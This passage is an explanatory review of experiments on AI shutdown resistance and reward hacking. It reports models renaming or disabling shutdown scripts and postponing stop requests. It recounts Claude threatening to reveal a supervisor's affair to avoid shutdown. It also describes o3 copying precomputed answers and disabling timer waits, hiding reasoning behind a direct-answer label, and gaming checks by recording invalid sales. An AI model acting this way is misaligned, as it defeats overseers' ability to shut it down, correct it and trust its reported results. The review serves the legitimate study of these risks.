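Unlike those five agents, language models don't choose by a formula. Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it towards responses that earn reward, but nobody gives it a utility function to maximise. A model that avoids shutdown may be following an instruction, repeating a habit that earned reward in training, or imitating something it has read. Experiments on language models therefore test the theory only indirectly. They can show whether the predicted behaviour occurs, and researchers can change one detail at a time to find out what it depends on.

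### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad describes *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* as the most comprehensive study so far. In it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

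Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with a shutdown, which cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was told to comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

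Thorstad finds the original rates unsurprising. The models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. The theory leads to the same expectation, because someone else controls the shutdown, it blocks unfinished work, and a capable model can easily get around a script.

Thorstad also doubts that the study supports predictions of catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on whether the models carried on, the researchers used only one task, and nearly all the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from Grok 4. Thorstad suggests that most of the results from the other 12 models count against widespread resistance. However, the three models that resisted most were the most capable of the 13, so the weaker models may be a poor guide to later models.

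### Survival or an unfinished task?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* follows up on early results that Palisade Research published from the same maths test. The team ran its own version on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each of several sets of instructions. It counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command, and so let the shutdown happen, in its next turn.

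| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

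These rates aren't comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues, who counted only successful resistance. Here, a model also failed if it looked around the file system before complying. In some failed runs, Gemini misunderstood how to accept the shutdown and stopped issuing commands altogether. But in others, it tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

The team also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote after the shutdown message. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. The team compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

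With Google DeepMind's clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. Schlatter and colleagues had also clarified their instructions, but some resistance remained. When Google DeepMind tried those instructions in its version of the test, they worked less well than its own.

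The last row of the table fits the theory, because a model that has already submitted its answers has nothing left to lose on the task if it is shut down. The threat to wipe the model is harder to interpret. Wiping does no more damage to the task than an ordinary shutdown would, so the threat increases the loss only for a model that has goals beyond the maths problems. The team also introduced the threat only after it had made shutdown the top priority and resistance had already disappeared. Adding the threat to the original instructions would have better tested whether the size of the loss matters.

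Readers of the post disagreed about what it showed. One argued that the models had worked out that staying on would help with their task, and that this is the reasoning that worries safety researchers. On this view, the clearer instructions outweighed the reasoning without removing it. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that is useful, and training on longer tasks will probably make such reasoning stronger.

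One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would stop the model's current task, or because training has taught the model to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the first explanation accounted for all the results, and so no longer saw the test as evidence for the second. The critic answered that a model could resist without such training, because even with a new goal in every session, it could conclude each time that staying on would help. The researcher replied that people could then avoid the worst outcomes by writing suitable goals and constraints for each session.

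The critic is right about the theory, since none of its steps requires an agent to value its own survival. But the experiment supports the researcher's narrower claim, because it gives no sign of a motive that outlasts the task. Another reader proposed replacing the maths problems with a goal the model had acquired in training, and one of the researchers expected this to make resistance stronger.

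### Does a greater threat produce more resistance?

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, made risky choices when its survival was threatened, and then added a few sentences to the end of each test.

| Sentences added | Risky choices |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Stressing the model's own value | 14.6% |
| Stressing its long-term interests | 17.5% |
| Stressing its task | 46.4% |

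Stressing the task had by far the largest effect, which again suggests that unfinished work matters more than survival. But the sentences about the task included a warning that the model would "become nothing" after a shutdown, so they raised both concerns. They also described the mission as the most important thing, which could have acted as an instruction to put it first.

Thorstad recounts a better-known case in which the resistance was more harmful. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model may do something seriously wrong to avoid being shut down, but a single scenario can't show how its behaviour would change if it had less to lose.

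### Shutdown requests during software work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test shutdown in more realistic settings. In *ShutdownMod*, they took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and AI agents.

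The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and SWE-chat. They used six versions of the shutdown request at ten points in each task or session, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to verify the request. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

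The researchers also ran two other versions on Terminal-Bench. One had no signature check. In the other, someone had planted a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its work, and here the model *should* carry on.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
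| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, but it ignored all but one of the planted requests and complied with every request it could check. The models' stated reasons partly support this. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the models called the request suspicious, while in 22% they put the task first.

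Caution doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one test, Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work. In 19% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the action for postponing.

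The wording of the request mattered too. In all three settings, models complied most often when they were told in the request that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the models' changes. This resembles Google DeepMind's finding that models accept a shutdown once their task is over, since in both cases the model has nothing to gain by continuing.

Another request warned that the model had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once. Without the signature check, this request produced the most non-compliance on both benchmarks, 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. One response from Kimi read, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Kimi treated the order to stop as a deadline for applying the fix with the remaining budget.

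On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. A bug fix that nobody has submitted is worth nothing, so a shutdown just before the end wastes all the work, and the model can have more at stake as it gets closer to finishing. In the energy example, the agent has less at stake as its work proceeds, because it keeps its results if someone shuts it down after 16 units. Non-compliance did not follow the SWE-bench pattern on Terminal-Bench, where it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, or on SWE-chat, where it hardly changed.

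Biyani and colleagues tested only what models do after a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Their results also can't show whether models have improved since the maths test. Grok 4 resisted the most in that test and Grok 4.6 almost always complied in this one, but both the model and the test had changed.

### Charging for tokens

Language models usually learn to write fewer tokens when developers penalise each token during training. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Before each move, a model could write a plan or act without one. The researchers subtracted 0.001 or 0.005 from the reward for every token of planning. The penalised models planned less often and wrote shorter plans than models trained without a penalty,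 but their scores hardly differed.

The researchers suggest that a well-trained model no longer needs to write its plans down, because training has built much of the strategy into the model. If so, another token of planning adds almost nothing to the score, and even a small penalty per token makes it not worth writing. The models were economising, since they did use fewer tokens.

The effect of a penalty on planning depends on when it is applied. In earlier trials, Paglieri and colleagues penalised long responses, invalid actions and frequent planning, and the models often stopped planning altogether. Models gain little from planning until they have learned to do it well. Without prior training on examples of planning, models that could plan averaged 0.210, compared with 0.274 for models that never planned. A penalty at that stage discourages planning before it becomes useful.

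Writing fewer plans may also have a drawback that the score doesn't reflect. People could steer the trained models by writing plans for them. With this help, a model completed the game by mining a diamond, which no model did alone. The researchers consider written plans indispensable for understanding and controlling such models.

Developers can also limit an answer's length instead of penalizing each token. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, a method they call truncation. An answer that runs out of space gets no credit for what would have followed, unlike an episode truncated by a time limit. Tokens up to the limit carry no penalty, so the method works like a deadline rather than a marginal cost.

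Training shortened the average answer of a model with 7 billion parameters from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, a reduction of 69%, and slightly improved the model's accuracy on all five maths benchmarks. A smaller model's answers became 77% shorter, and its accuracy also improved. Earlier attempts at truncation had reduced accuracy, which Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute to the training algorithm. At the start of training, for example, all 16 attempts at nearly half the problems received no reward, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned little from the harder problems. The researchers left out problems on which every attempt got the same reward and made two other changes to the algorithm.

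They then tried several more complicated length penalties with the improved algorithm. None gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the rest. Each only gave a different balance between length and accuracy, much as changing λ does in the formula for a marginal cost.

These results don't show that a model would accept a charge or limit that it could evade. The Crafter models wrote only a plan and a move, so they had few places to hide extra reasoning. In the truncation experiments, the training software cut off each answer at the limit, which the model could not lift.

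### Long answers with a short label

When a penalty for reasoning depends on how an answer is labelled, models can learn to change the label without using fewer tokens. Some developers train models to either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can fail because the training software classifies an answer as direct if it starts with the marker that normally ends the reasoning. A model can therefore write the marker first, reason at length afterwards, and still get the higher reward.

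A model called AutoThink was an extreme case. After its first stage of training, its supposedly direct answers to a set of competition problems averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers that it openly reasoned about. The designers had wanted to save tokens, but the reward depended on a label rather than on token count. True energy use can differ from a meter reading in the same way. The model needn't have planned the deception, since training reinforces whatever earns more reward.

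Gan and colleagues improved the measurement. After a model reasons openly, it writes out a solution, which should be about as long as a genuine direct answer. They therefore set a limit for each problem at twice the average length of these solutions. A direct answer over the limit got a reward of −2, even if it was correct. After training, hidden reasoning appeared in fewer than 10% of direct answers on every benchmark, and the models used about half as many tokens as before.

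### Altering the timer

Some models also tamper with the measurement of their performance. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that cheated on programming tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

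METR found cheating in about a quarter of o3's runs on this task. The figure includes both tampering with the timer and copying the answer, so it isn't a rate for timer tampering alone. On another speed task, which used a script for training a language model, o3 cheated in every run, typically by preparing the result in advance so that the script would seem very fast. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that the scoring software for that task compares the trained model with a reference version, so a program can pass by copying the reference and skipping the training.

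Such behaviour was much rarer across a larger and more varied set of tasks, where METR found it in fewer than 1% of runs. One possible reason is that o3 could read all the scoring code for the tasks where it cheated most. Those tasks may also have been harder.

METR tested whether instructions would reduce cheating, with 20 runs for each version of the script task. Without extra instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of its first responses. The rate was also 80% when the instructions said not to cheat, 95% when they asked for methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when they said the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. Yet when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics processor task matched what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times.

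People cheat on timers too. METR pays human testers for good scores, and on rare occasions it has caught them starting their clocks late.

Researchers call any unintended behaviour that scores well *specification gaming*. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports it in about 30% of solutions to GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make software run faster. Another language model identified the cheating, after people had checked hundreds of cases to tune it.

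In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models on tasks beyond programming. In one of their eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the scoring software checks only the format. In another, the model has a sales target that it can reach only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so the most and Claude models the least.

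They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in non-programming settings and 301% in programming settings, perhaps because much of the training used programming problems.

More reasoning during the test also led to slightly more gaming. All six models in the comparison gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. This weakly supports Kinniment's idea that penalizing an agent for thinking could keep it from finding loopholes. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning at all, so some loopholes take little thought to find.

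### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated both self-preservation and reward hacking (also called specification gaming) as "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behaviour. None of the studies gave strong reason to think that its results would carry over to real use. By this standard, the experimental evidence for shutdown resistance and for reward hacking is about equally strong.

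The rates are hard to compare because shutdown resistance ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the model and the instructions, and gaming from under 1% to 100% depending on the task. But both kinds of experiment included o3. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced its resistance to 2%, while it still planned to cheat in 80% of runs when instructed not to. In this model, at least, cheating on a speed score was harder to stop than shutdown resistance, although theorists predict the resistance more confidently.

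Part of this difference may come from the wording. The shutdown instruction named the behaviour it was meant to prevent, while "do not cheat" left o3 to decide what counted as cheating. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the specific exploit, gaming fell in every model except one that had already rarely gamed. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming settings.

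Whether shutdown blocked the assigned task explains the shutdown results better than how much the model would lose. Models stopped resisting when the task was complete, and resisted least when someone had cancelled it. Only *Survive at All Costs* found that a greater threat had an effect, and even there, sentences about the task had the largest effect. The cheating results depended instead on whether the model could influence a score without doing the work. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores during these tests, so it had probably learned to cheat in training. The ideal agent, by contrast, tampers with a meter only if it gains from doing so.

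One of the eight gaming settings comes close to comparing different losses. A model works as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. Depending on the run, one message recommends replacing either the email assistant or the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service. If the model hides the message more often when it would be replaced itself, the threat to itself must be the cause. But the setting doesn't vary how much the model stands to lose or include a resource cost for comparison.

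None of these experiments varied both the size of the loss and its source. To do so, researchers could give a model ten problems and interrupt it with either one or eight left to solve. In one version an operator would shut it down, in another a token cap would stop it, and in a third each further token would lower its score. This penalty could depend either on the tokens the model actually used or on a counter that it could alter. The instructions would have to be equally clear in every version, and each obstacle equally easy to get around. If the size of the loss explains the behaviour, models should interfere more when eight problems are left, whatever the source. If the source matters as the theory implies, models should leave a penalty based on actual use alone even with eight problems left, but tamper with the counter even with only one left.
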